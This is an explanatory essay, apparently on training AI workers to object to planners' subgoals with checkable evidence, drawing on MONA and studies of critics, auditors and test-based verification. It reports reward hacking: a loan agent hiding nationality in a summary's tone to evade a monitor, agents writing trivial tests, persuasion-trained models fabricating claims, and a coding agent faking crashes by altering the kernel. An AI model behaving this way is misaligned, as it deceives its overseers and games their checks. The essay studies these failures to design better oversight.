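# Requiring AI objections to carry checkable claims so that they can be graded on the spot

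## Why it is hard to reward an AI for objecting well

People usually split a long project into short tasks before giving it to AI systems. Often a human planner sets the subgoals and assigns them to workers, which are AI systems trained to carry out short tasks that someone else sets. A worker deals with the details of its task more closely than the planner does, so it will sometimes be the first to find that a subgoal is mistaken. It may then raise an objection, a statement that the assigned subgoal has a flaw. How often and how well it objects depends largely on what its training rewarded, and it is not obvious what a developer should reward.

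Suppose a company is moving its customer records to a new database. The planner tells a worker to merge all records that share an email address, assuming they are duplicates. The worker finds that some of them belong to different people, such as a married couple who share an address or four employees of a small firm who all use the office account. If the worker merges the records anyway, the result will pass the planner's check, which only counts the remaining duplicates, and nobody will notice the mistake until invoices go to the wrong people weeks later. If the worker objects, the planner can change the rule in a minute.

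A developer who trains such a worker computes its reward over an episode, a bounded stretch of activity that here starts when the subgoal arrives and ends when the worker returns either the merged file or an objection. Under myopic training, the developer rewards each action only by what someone can judge within its episode, never by later consequences, so the misdirected invoices cannot affect the worker's reward. The case for accepting this restriction comes from work on reward hacking, in which a trained agent gets a high reward through behaviour its designer did not want. The restriction still seems perverse, since the invoices are the whole reason for objecting.

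### Foresight without outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, an agent receives a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which had to work together to earn the reward. The paper describes the multi-step kind as much harder to detect, because early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones and a long strategy can lead to situations that people have no experience judging. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking.

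Write s₀ for the situation the agent is in now, a₀ for the action it takes, and r(s₀, a₀) for the reward that follows directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes an agent's highly rewarded actions more frequent, favours the action that maximises

r(s₀, a₀) + E[ γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The terms in the bracket are the rewards of later steps, up to the last. E averages over the ways events may unfold, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that lie further off. Long-range planning comes from this bracket: an action that earns nothing now still becomes more frequent if it opens the way to reward later. Multi-step reward hacking comes from the same place. Myopic optimisation therefore deletes the bracket and maximises only

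r(s₀, a₀)

An agent trained this way has no incentive to set anything up for later, whether good or bad. The worker in the example would merge the records and collect its reward. To restore some foresight, MONA splits the reward in two and maximises

r_I(s₀, a₀) + r_A(s₀, a₀)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is approval, an overseer's estimate of how far the action improves the prospects of the whole task. The overseer can foresee the misdirected invoices and approve the objection on that ground, without waiting for any invoice to go out. In practice the researchers cut each recorded run into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward where the environment does not already include it, and train on the steps separately.

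The method requires that approval not depend on the observed consequences of the action. In *MONA*, a blog post that shares its short title with the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow the overseer to draw on the agent's own explanation, a forecasting exercise or thousands of hours of research, but not on what happened. If the overseer played the project out to the end and approved actions according to the result, the approval term would amount to the deleted bracket, and the training would be ordinary reinforcement learning again. The rule still allows a good deal of checking. For example, a grader can open the customer file and confirm that two people share an address, because that was already true when the worker objected and doesn't reveal what the objection led to.

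The researchers tested the method on a loan-review task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The agent first summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Another model read the summary and deducted reward for any hint of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time, which gave the agent an incentive to convey nationality undetected. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent did this by describing near-identical finances in a warmer or more doubtful tone depending on nationality. It scored higher than cash flow alone allows and incurred almost no penalty. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left the rest of each application unchanged, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent trained on the same rewards,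 except that the reward for the decision did not flow back to the summary. It reached roughly the 70% that is possible without nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not change its performance.

This is good evidence that cutting the link between steps removes a hack that depends on the link. It is weaker evidence that the agent will then do something useful, because that depends on the approval function. Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training finds the policy that is best over the full horizon, but the proof assumes an ideal approval function. In another of their experiments, an agent wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests, and MONA did not. But David Lindner, a coauthor of the paper, acknowledged in an interview with Daniel Filan that a reward for correct tests alone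 would have treated trivial and thorough tests about equally. The AI rater favored thorough tests without being instructed to, and Lindner thought this was probably the main reason the MONA agent kept writing them.

### Three tempting rewards

A developer has to decide what the approval of a worker's objections should measure. Rewarding the worker when the project goes better after it objects would break the rule on which MONA rests, because this is an outcome-based reward, one that depends on what happens after the action. It would also encourage the wrong objections. A worker could raise measured success by objecting to a strict acceptance test and proposing a lenient one, much as the programming agent made its own tests trivial. It would also be hard to tell whether an objection helped, because the planner either keeps the original subgoal or accepts the change, and nobody finds out how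 the other option would have turned out.

Milder versions of the idea run into the same trouble. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model take the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later self. It learned to sway the frozen model instead, again through the tone of the summary, and nationality crept back into the decisions. (Some developers of critic models reward a criticism by the quality of the revision that follows, which shortens the wait but keeps the dependence on what came next.)

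It is quicker to measure whether the planner gave way. The answer can arrive within the episode, so the reward is properly myopic, and a planner who changes the merge rule has presumably seen some reason to. But the reward goes to whatever moved the planner. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on nearly this reward. They used criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. One model argued for conviction over three turns, and another, acting as juror, gave a number after each turn for how strongly it leaned towards convicting. The persuader's reward was the rise in that number, plus a little for correct formatting.

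Against a stubborn juror, whose belief started at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, training increased the average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games against a juror who began undecided. Honest methods such as logical appeals were associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were misrepresentation and coercion, and a reward based on belief alone does not distinguish between these methods.

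Wei and colleagues also tried to fix the reward by subtracting a penalty for each dishonest or coercive tactic that an auditing model found. After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut such tactics by 57% for the smaller model, but it also limited the gain in persuasiveness to 27%. It reduced coercion more than distortion. The same model served as auditor and juror, so the counts include its errors, and a game between a prosecutor and a juror is quite different from a worker questioning a subgoal. Still, fabrications could be counted only because the game had a fixed list of evidence, which a planner hearing a free-form objection usually lacks.

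*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found that where extra training for persuasion made models more persuasive, it tended to make them less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect measure of human approval learned to convince evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved and mistaken approval grew much less. But on question-answering tasks, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A worker rewarded only for being right might likewise find the fault in the merge rule but fail to convince the planner of it.

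A developer might therefore ignore the planner's reaction and have a grader score the objection as a piece of reasoning. The grader is whatever person, program or model checks an objection and sets its reward. It may reward rhetorical force, meaning anything in an objection that sways the grader but has no bearing on whether the objection is true. For example, a polished paragraph on the risks of identity resolution may outscore a blunt note that rows 212 and 640 are two different people.

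*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for research ideas. The researchers had a language model write 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers. Some versions changed only the style, while others were stripped of much of their substance or made faulty. The researchers then paired strong ideas in plain prose with weak ideas in persuasive prose. On average, four general-purpose AI judges scored the strong idea higher only 55.4% of the time.

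That average covers a wide spread. Without background literature, one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, preferred the strong idea in 94% of pairs, and another, Llama-3.1-8B, in 1%. Excluding Llama, the average is 70%. A tie also counted as a failure, so some of the shortfall may reflect judges that gave everything much the same score. None of the four judges is among the strongest models now available, and they compared research ideas, not objections. Telling the judges to allow for style hardly helped, at 57.1%. A separately trained module that labelled the style of each text for the judge brought the figure to 89.9%, though the judges' scores still changed when only the style did. A developer who rewards objections for how well they read should expect the AI to learn to exploit whatever weakness is left in the judge.

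### What one-step training leaves in place

MONA does not help with rewards for persuasion or style, because in both cases the hack fits inside a single episode. A fabricated statistic or an imposing tone can earn the reward without any later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, but the same theorem leaves it with an incentive to control its own approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will lead to good results. They also note that an overseer may let the agent explain its action before giving approval, and that this "can make single-step reward hacking more likely". The warning applies fully to objections, because they consist almost entirely of explanation, which is optional in most other tasks.

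Farquhar and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a single step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead an overseer than ten steps do, and that single-step hacks are often easier to spot and stop. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and a penalty for long programs was enough to discourage it. Nobody has an equally simple penalty for misleading arguments. But Farquhar and colleagues also advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. The same approach might work for objections, because a grader that cannot reliably judge a whole argument may be able to judge smaller pieces of it.

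Filan raised a further worry from an earlier essay by Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves actions by imagining the future can be fooled by the imagined result of a hack. The risk is greatest when the overseer can predict a good-looking result but not how it comes about. An overseer who can predict neither has no special reason to approve the hack, and one who can predict both will reject it. Lindner agreed with this description but thought overseers would rarely be in the middle position. It may be fairly common with objections, though. For example, a planner can easily see that a worker's suggested change would finish a migration a week early but miss that it saves the time by dropping a check.

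The natural response is to train a better overseer, but the results of an early attempt are hard to interpret. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the simplest of the original test environments, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can collect more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. In the MONA team's released data, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA with an ideal overseer produced no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with two simple classifiers trained on sample runs. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the first minus the second served as approval. Heath's best run showed no hacking, but intended behaviour fell to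 11.9%.

The agent mostly failed at the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once, so the agent may have failed to hack only because it had too little training to do much at all. Judging a worker's objections only by the absence of bad ones creates the same ambiguity, because a worker that never objects makes no bad objections either.

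One proposal is to require every objection to name the suspected flaw, give evidence for it and offer a concrete alternative, all in claims that a grader can check before the episode ends. The worker's reward would then depend on whether the grader finds those claims true, not on the planner's decision, the project's later outcome or how well the objection is written.

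## Stating the flaw and the evidence

Suppose the company's migration has moved on, and the planner gives the worker a new subgoal: "Drop the column `tax_region` from the `customers` table. Nothing reads it any more. All nightly jobs must keep running." The worker looks through the code and finds that the billing export, which runs every night, still reads the column. In the proposed format, its objection would look like this:

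| Field | The worker's entry |
|---|---|
| Words objected to | "Nothing reads it any more." |
| Claim | The billing export reads `tax_region` and will stop with an error once the column is gone. |
| Witness | Line 88 of `billing/export.py`: `SELECT id, name, tax_region FROM customers`. Also the attached test, which fails. |
| Why it matters | The subgoal says "All nightly jobs must keep running", and the export is a nightly job. |

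The attached test is a few lines of Python:

```python
def test_billing_export_survives_the_drop():
    db = copy_of_staging_database()
    db.execute("ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN tax_region")
    result = run_billing_export(db)
    assert result.exit_code == 0
```

The test copies a practice version of the database, drops the column from the copy, runs the export and expects it to finish normally, which programs signal with exit code 0. It fails, because the export stops with an error about a missing column. Without the `DROP COLUMN` line the same test passes, so the failure comes from the planned change and not from, say, an expired password. (The full form also asks what the planner should do instead, such as changing the export first.)

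The same worker could have written this:

> Dropping columns from a live customer table is one of the most common causes of serious outages, and experienced engineers never do it lightly. Financial systems in particular tend to have hidden dependencies that surface only weeks later, when the damage is done. Given the stakes for our customers, I strongly urge you to pause this step until the whole team has reviewed it.

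A planner might well give way to this objection, and in this case that would be right. But the worker could send the same paragraph about any column in any database, including one that nothing has read for years, so a grader could find every sentence plausible and still know nothing about `tax_region`.

### What each field is for

Most of the evidence about these fields comes from systems that criticise finished work, such as proofs, software patches and scientific papers. None of these systems had a worker object to a planner's subgoal, but the fields carry over to that case fairly easily.

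Quoting the planner's exact words gives the grader a short passage to check. A program can confirm that the planner wrote those words, and the worker can't attack a careless paraphrase or switch to a different passage once checking has begun. If the objection concerns work under review, the quotation is a line of code or a step in a proof.

The claim has to be specific enough to turn out false. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) applies this requirement strictly. Language models attack one another's answers to mathematical questions, and a critic fails if it names the wrong error in a flawed answer, for example by calling a proof circular when the proof actually omits a case. By the same rule, a worker that predicted wrong totals in the billing export would fail, because the export would produce no totals. Under a looser rule, a worker could attach a vague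 suspicion to every subgoal and collect a reward whenever anything was wrong with one, though the strict rule does seem harsh on a worker that was right to be worried.

Some true claims aren't worth a planner's time. For example, the worker might find that a comment in the database schema misspells "region" and prove it with an exact quotation. The field for why the flaw matters is meant to exclude such objections. Marro and colleagues likewise reject a criticism that is technically correct but concerns only notation or presentation. This field is usually harder to check than the others because importance is a matter of judgement, but it is easier to check when the worker can point to a condition the planner has stated, as it can here.

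Finally, the worker may leave the form empty, because always requiring a flaw would teach it to invent one. In the mathematics benchmark, a critic must either accept the answer or give a criticism with a witness, and critics accepted about two thirds of the answers they saw.

### Witnesses and three types of claim

Marro and colleagues define a witness as an object that certifies an error and can be verified from a local excerpt of the work alone. It may be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test, an algebra slip in one step or two contradictory statements. A domain is witness-admitting if incorrect answers in it have witnesses. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify. A reader who can't certify a 50-page proof may still be able to tell whether line 12 follows from line 11. Matters of taste don't qualify, and Marro and colleagues leave open whether policy analysis or ethical reasoning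 does.

They write the check as

Check(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved

where w is the witness, q the question, a the answer and B the budget of the verifier, who is the grader in a worker's case. "Unresolved" means that the verifier could not settle the matter within the budget. The verifier must also be sound, which means that it never upholds an invalid witness. If it is sound, an upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong. The absence of a witness proves much less, only that the answer survived the critics who attacked it.

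In this scheme, a subgoal is both the planner's answer to the question of how to complete the project and the question that the worker has to answer. All three claim types that Marro and colleagues distinguish therefore apply to it.

In an incorrectness claim, the objector alleges a specific error. The objection about `tax_region` is one, because the planner stated that nothing reads the column, but the billing export does.

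An ill-posedness claim is an objection that the question is underspecified, inconsistent or ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. Suppose the planner had written "drop the tax column" and the table held both `tax_region` and `tax_id`. The witness would be the two readings and the different tables they produce.

An obscurity claim is an objection that nobody can verify the answer within the budget because a crucial step is missing or too imprecise. For example, the planner might write "Finance has confirmed that the column is safe to drop" without giving a name, a date or a record. The worker could point out that these details are missing without knowing whether the column is in use.

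In the benchmark, an upheld claim of incorrectness or obscurity counts against the answer, while an upheld claim of ill-posedness removes the question. Counting obscurity against the answer makes sense in a contest, where a model could otherwise hide its errors by skipping steps. The rule works less well for planners, because they seldom justify every instruction and a worker could correctly claim that almost any subgoal is obscure. The verdict also depends on how much time the grader has, since a grader with an hour may find the confirmation from Finance that a grader with one minute could not.

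### Five kinds of evidence

Soundness is hard to achieve, and how close a grader comes to it depends on the kind of evidence in the witness field.

| Evidence | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | The words stand in the named file or message | Whether they mean what the worker takes them to mean | Words out of context, or from an old version |
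| Failing test or reproduction | The system behaves in a certain way under certain conditions | Whether that behaviour is wrong, and whether the conditions ever arise in use | A wrong expected value, or a failure with another cause |
| Counterexample | A general statement is false | Whether a narrower statement would be enough for the subgoal | A case that the statement never covered |
| Source lookup | A figure or statement matches its source | Whether the source is right | An error that the source shares |
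| Search for something missing | Certain terms do not occur in certain places | Whether the thing exists elsewhere or under another name | A poor choice of search terms |

Counterexamples are the clearest of these. If the planner claims that anyone can rebuild `tax_region` from a customer's postcode, the worker can refute it by citing just two customers who share a postcode but have different tax regions. The grader can check this by looking up two rows. The column may still be safe to drop if the exceptions are closed accounts, but the planner would have to make that as a new claim.

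### Quotations and missing things

The planner's sentence "Nothing reads it any more" is a claim that something is missing. A single quotation can refute such a claim, but searching can't fully prove it. For example, a search of the code for `tax_region` would miss a report that fetches every column with `SELECT *` without naming this one.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built this asymmetry into a checker. A language model, Grok 4.5, compared reviewers' criticisms of 101 machine-learning papers with the papers themselves. It could call a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper and a program confirmed that the words were there. It could uphold a criticism only if the criticism alleged that something was missing and the model had searched for it under at least three terms,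 such as synonyms and abbreviations, without finding it. In one typical case, a reviewer was surprised that a paper did not mention a certain study, and the checker found a sentence discussing it.

Of 5,527 criticisms that the paper alone could settle, the checker refuted 18.2% and upheld 34.1%. It rated nearly half as partial, unclear or impossible to settle from the text. Some of these were certainly correct, but a search cannot confirm that a number in a table is wrong or that a proof step doesn't follow, so the checker could not uphold correct criticisms of that kind. To get credit for one, a reviewer would have needed different evidence, such as a recalculation or a counterexample.

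The refutations have a weakness too. The checker read the final version of each paper, which the authors could revise after the reviews, and 89.1% of all the criticisms it refuted assumed that something was missing. Some of these criticisms may have been right about the submission and looked false only because the authors had added what the reviewer asked for. A worker's correct objection could look false in the same way if the planner repaired the export before the grader opened the file. Naming the version of the file in the witness field prevents this.

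The program confirmed only that the eight words appeared in the paper. The language model judged whether they answered the criticism. To test its judgement, Liu and colleagues took 25 sentences from papers and turned each into a complaint that the paper left this point out. They ran the checker on each complaint twice, once with the paper it came from, which contained the point, and once with an unrelated paper, which didn't. The checker was right in 48 of 50 cases, but these were easy because the point was either plainly there or completely absent. A quotation that half answers a criticism is harder to judge, and the checker was instructed to call such cases partial.

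Another result bears on rewarding a worker when the planner gives way. After the reviews, a senior reviewer called an area chair wrote a note explaining the decision on each paper. These notes included about 5% of the issues that only one reviewer had raised, both for issues the checker had upheld and for those it had refuted. They included more than half of the issues that three or more reviewers had raised. A false criticism would have been about as likely as a true one to earn a reward for influencing the area chair.

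Sometimes the worker itself has to claim that something is missing, for example that nobody has backed up the column. It should then list the search terms it used and the places it searched, so that the grader can repeat the search and try a few terms of its own. Requiring three terms doesn't ensure a good search, since a worker can meet the requirement with three bad ones.

### Looking up the source

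A worker might support its objection by citing the company's data dictionary, which lists what each column is for. The grader can look up the entry in seconds. If the entry shows that billing uses `tax_region`, the citation is accurate, but the entry may be three years old and out of date.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how much this kind of check misses. It studied CrossAudit, a system in which a model from one company audits the work of a model from another, while ordinary code verifies whatever code can. Under one of its rules, every number in a scientific report must come with the file and passage it was taken from, and a program checks the number against that source. This check flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or with the log of the run, but none of the 25 reports whose wrong result also appeared in both the results file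 and the log. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and in 21 cases its finding correctly described the fault, according to a rating that Dong added after seeing the results.

Looking up a quotation reliably shows whether the worker copied it accurately, but not whether the source is right. This matters more when the worker could have written the source itself. If an AI cites a log that it keeps, the log gives the grader no evidence to rely on. A grader could guard against this by accepting only sources that existed before the episode or that the worker could not edit.

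### Failing tests and reproductions

A quotation shows that line 88 reads the column, but the export might be dead code that no job has run since last year. The failing test is stronger evidence because it shows what happens when the code runs.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such tests compulsory in *TESTJACK*. Their system, TestJack, audits AI-written code that has already passed a programming benchmark's official tests. The auditing model must write a runnable test to demonstrate each issue it suspects. An issue without a test becomes a note and cannot count as serious, however alarming its description.

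The auditor works with separate copies of the software, one containing the code under audit and another containing the benchmark's reference solution. The auditor's test must fail on the code under audit and pass on the reference solution. A second model then compares the test with the original task instructions and rejects it if it checks for behaviour the instructions don't require.

In one case, the task was to write code that moves readers' notes between records of a library catalogue and counts the notes it fails to move because of a conflict. The audited code returned 1 whenever there was any conflict, so it passed the official test, which contained exactly one. TestJack's auditor wrote a test with a variable number of conflicts, which this code could not pass.

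*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied the same step in a less tidy setting. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, receive many bug reports from AI reviewers. These reports usually explain a suspected bug in words and leave the maintainer to find out whether it is real. The researchers took 100 recent reports from Sashiko, a reviewing system that Google maintains, and built ReproCue, which tries to write a program to trigger each bug.

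ReproCue made the kernel crash in 52 cases, and in 49 of them the crash matched the report. In the other three, it triggered a similar fault elsewhere in the code and misidentified it as the reported one. Other tools' crashes matched the report far less often. An automated method that steers generated inputs towards a suspected location produced 27 crashes, of which 9 matched. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running the same underlying model as ReproCue, produced 24 crashes, of which 13 matched. Eight of its crashes came from changing the kernel's source code or interfering with the kernel from inside, so they were not evidence of the reported fault.

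A grader should therefore run the worker's test on an untouched copy of the system and compare the error with the claim. In the example, the export should stop because `tax_region` does not exist. If the export stops because the test deleted the whole table, the worker has proved nothing about the column.

Wu and colleagues sent their 49 programs to the maintainers, who confirmed 34 of the bugs (69.4%). The confirmation rate for ordinary Sashiko reports, which contain only text, was 9.3%. A program that triggers a bug surely helps a busy maintainer, but the difference between these rates overstates how much, because the researchers sent only the reports they had reproduced, which were already more likely to be true.

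The other 51 reports were not shown to be false. Of the 100 reports, 61 needed an unusual set-up, such as a different type of processor, extra memory or special tools. Some kernel bugs also corrupt data without causing a crash. When Wu and colleagues tried ReproCue on 100 bugs already known to be real, it reproduced 64. At that rate, a grader that rejected every objection it failed to reproduce would reject about a third of the true ones. It should mark such objections "unresolved" instead.

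ReproCue searched for 73 minutes on an average report, which is far too long for a grader that has to check many objections. If the worker does the searching and hands over the finished program, the grader only has to run it.

### When the test is wrong

A test has a set-up, an action and an expected value. Mistakes in the set-up or the action often show up when someone runs the test without the planned change and it fails anyway. The expected value is what the test's author believes should happen, and a mistake there is more dangerous because the test's failure still looks normal.

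If the worker's test had required the exported file to contain 14 columns, it would pass before the drop and fail afterwards, as the original test does. But it would also fail if someone had already rewritten the export to work without `tax_region`, because the file would then contain 13 columns. The planner never asked for 14 columns, so the test would fail on a harmless change.

Yao and colleagues describe two real cases of this kind. In one, the task was to add a flag to a text display that shows whether the display is following the newest entries. The instructions did not specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off, and the reference solution set it to false. All 30 audited solutions set it to true whenever the display was at the end, an equally sensible reading, and all of them failed the auditor's test.

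The other task involved a program that monitors websites and reports when one has recovered after a given number of successful checks. The test required two successes. The reference solution reset its counter before reporting, so it gave the count as 0, while all seven audited solutions reported 2. The instructions again did not specify which count to report. In both cases the reference solution passed the test, so a passing reference solution is not enough to validate an expected value.

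Yao and colleagues catch such cases with a rule of thumb. If the instructions do not state a requirement and most of the models that attempted the task ignored it, they blame the instructions, not the code. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had ambiguous instructions. They admit that the rule can fail, because models may all misread a task in the same way or skip a requirement that they understood. They also tried a shortcut that reused each test on other solutions to the same task without reassessing the test. Only 49.2% of the solutions it faulted had also failed the full audit, and they attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous instructions.

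A worker usually has no reference solution, since nobody has carried out the subgoal yet. For such cases, TestJack's instructions say that the auditor may take the expected value from an explicit clause in the specification, the established behaviour of the software or a small independent implementation. The worker in the example has the first two, because the planner wrote that all nightly jobs must keep running, and the export does run while the column is there. The sentence the worker quotes to explain why the flaw matters therefore also justifies its test's expected result. If the worker can find no such sentence, it probably has an ill-posedness claim, and it should show the planner the two readings and ask which one is meant.

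### How often models find a real flaw

Requiring witnesses is of little use if workers can't produce them. In the TestJack study, GPT-5.5, which was no longer OpenAI's newest model, audited 4,487 solutions and produced confirmed failing tests against 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. All 4,487 had passed their official tests, and they came from strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that human developers had screened, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 solutions to audit.

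These percentages show that a current model can write convincing counterexamples to a lot of code that looks finished. They are not success rates, because nobody knows how many of the remaining 2,942 solutions are also faulty. The model could also test its expectations against a reference solution, which made its work easier than a worker's would be.

Dong measured a success rate directly, on 110 short Python functions with known defects. All of them passed the tests that the auditor could see and failed others that it could not. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 10.7% of the defective functions in a single reading. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the defective functions, but also 16.0% of the correct ones. A model that reasoned at greater length did somewhat better, flagging 32.7% of the defective functions and 10.7% of the correct ones after four readings. An added instruction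 to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised the share flagged by 30.9 percentage points for defective functions and 20.7 points for correct ones.

The tasks account for some of the low success rate. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 defects, and two AI raters judged that 44 of these concerned behaviour the specification had never settled. Yao and colleagues had the same problem with their expected values. Even so, when an auditor catches only a tenth of the defects in one reading, a worker's decision not to object is weak evidence that a subgoal is sound.

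Dong also checked 20 supposedly correct functions that the auditor had flagged, comparing each function's output with the reference solution's on any specific inputs that the auditor's findings mentioned. The outputs differed for two functions, so the auditor may have been right about those. For nine, the outputs matched on every input, which left the complaints unsupported. The findings on the other nine contained no valid input, so they could not be tested this way.

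## Asking for a concrete alternative

A planner who learns that the billing export still reads `tax_region` knows that the subgoal can't stand as written, but still has to decide what to do instead. The last field of the form asks the worker for a proposal. Here it might write: "Make the export take the tax region from `billing_accounts`, which holds the same values, and then drop the column from `customers`." It would attach the change to line 88:

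```diff
- SELECT id, name, tax_region FROM customers
+ SELECT c.id, c.name, b.tax_region
+ FROM customers c
+ JOIN billing_accounts b ON b.customer_id = c.id
```

The planner can accept, refuse or improve the proposed change to the query, any of which takes less work than starting from an error message. The change also suggests that the worker has found the right place, since editing that one query makes the failing test pass. And it gives the grader something to check besides the evidence for the flaw.

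### What a grader can check at once

The planner required that the column be dropped and that all nightly jobs keep running. The grader can apply the worker's change to a copy of the practice database, drop the column and run every nightly job. This rules out the easiest alternative, leaving the column in place, which would protect the export but ignore the instruction. The grader can also rerun the worker's test, which should now pass.

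A change can pass that test without removing the flaw. The test checks only for exit code 0, so the worker could make the export ignore database errors. The export would then finish normally every night without billing anyone. To catch this, the grader can run the export before and after the change and compare the two files. The comparison might also expose an honest mistake in the worker's query, because `JOIN` leaves out any customer who has no row in `billing_accounts`.

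None of these checks shows that the alternative is good for the migration as a whole. The planner may intend to retire `billing_accounts` next month, or Finance may be about to buy a tax service that makes both tables unnecessary. Keeping the column a little longer might then take less work than the worker's fix, and the grader couldn't tell this from the code. A grader could ask for a forecast, as MONA allows, but a well-written case for the alternative could sway the forecaster. It seems safer to mark any claim that the alternative is better overall as unresolved and leave the choice to the planner.

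If the worker objects that an instruction is ambiguous, the alternative it offers is a new wording. For example, if the planner wrote "drop the tax column", the worker might propose "drop `tax_region` and keep `tax_id`". The grader can confirm that the new wording identifies only one column to drop, but not that the planner meant that column.

### Criticism without a fix

If the worker only has to name the flaw, whoever receives the objection has to find the repair. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured how often the recipient succeeds in mathematics. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. A reviewing model then accepted each solution or rejected it with a written critique, and the solver revised each rejected answer once.

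The most useful reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, came from a different model family. It rejected 28 solutions, of which 27 were wrong. The solver corrected 12 of these 27, replaced 12 with other wrong answers and left 3 unchanged, so its score rose to 64. When the solver's own model reviewed the solutions, it caught 41 of the 48 wrong answers but also rejected 18 of the 52 right ones. The solver corrected 9 of the wrong answers and replaced 23 with other wrong ones. With both reviewers, when the solver replaced a wrong answer, the new one was also wrong at least half the time. A reviewer that supplied the right answer would have spared the solver this step, but on an olympiad problem the reviewer would have to solve the problem to do so.

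The solver ignored 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. It acted on the other three, each time changing a right answer to a wrong one. In one case the right answer was 17, a count of circles through sets of three points. The reviewer objected that 17 such sets need not give 17 different circles, brought up the nine-point circle (which passes through nine special points of a triangle) and argued that the number must be smaller. The solver changed its answer to 7.

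The objection sounds learned and makes a definite claim. If the reviewer had been required to give a witness, it would have had to name two of the sets that lie on the same circle, which a grader could test with coordinates. Asking for an alternative would have helped less, because the grader would have to count the circles again to check a bare "7".

Another of Tanveer's examples is a problem that asked how many bishops fit on a chessboard if no diagonal may hold more than a fixed number. The right answer was 38. The same reviewer proposed an unexplained formula that gives 42, which implies a limit of three per diagonal. A chessboard has 15 diagonals in each direction. Two of them have one square and two have two squares, so under that limit the board holds at most 39 bishops. A grader could therefore reject 42 without knowing the right answer.

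Tanveer picked these cases because they were clear, so they may not be typical. The study is a small pilot, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution.

A critic can also help without offering a concrete alternative. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. The critique could be as general as saying that a condition was missing or that a boundary case needed checking. With Phi-4-mini as its critic, Phi-4 improved on its single-attempt scores, from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. In another pair, the critic could solve only 40% of a set of 60 competition problems itself, but it raised the stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference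 of two problems.

Some of the gain may come from having a second try, because the model without a critic answered only once. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. They counted a question as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On IFEval, the model scored 88.0% even with these bad critiques, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.8% with ordinary critiques. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 83.3% with the bad critiques, slightly worse than without revision, and 90.4% with the ordinary ones.

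A planner is often in the stronger model's position, because it knows the project's aims and may need only a hint. "Check what still reads this column" would probably have saved the billing export. But a grader can do little with such advice, because it is almost never false. When Jin and colleagues trained the stronger model with such critiques, they kept only those that were rated useful under a rubric and led to a correct revised answer. A grader has no answer key for a planner's subgoal, and waiting for the planner's revision would make the reward outcome-based.

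### A flaw, a trigger and a patch

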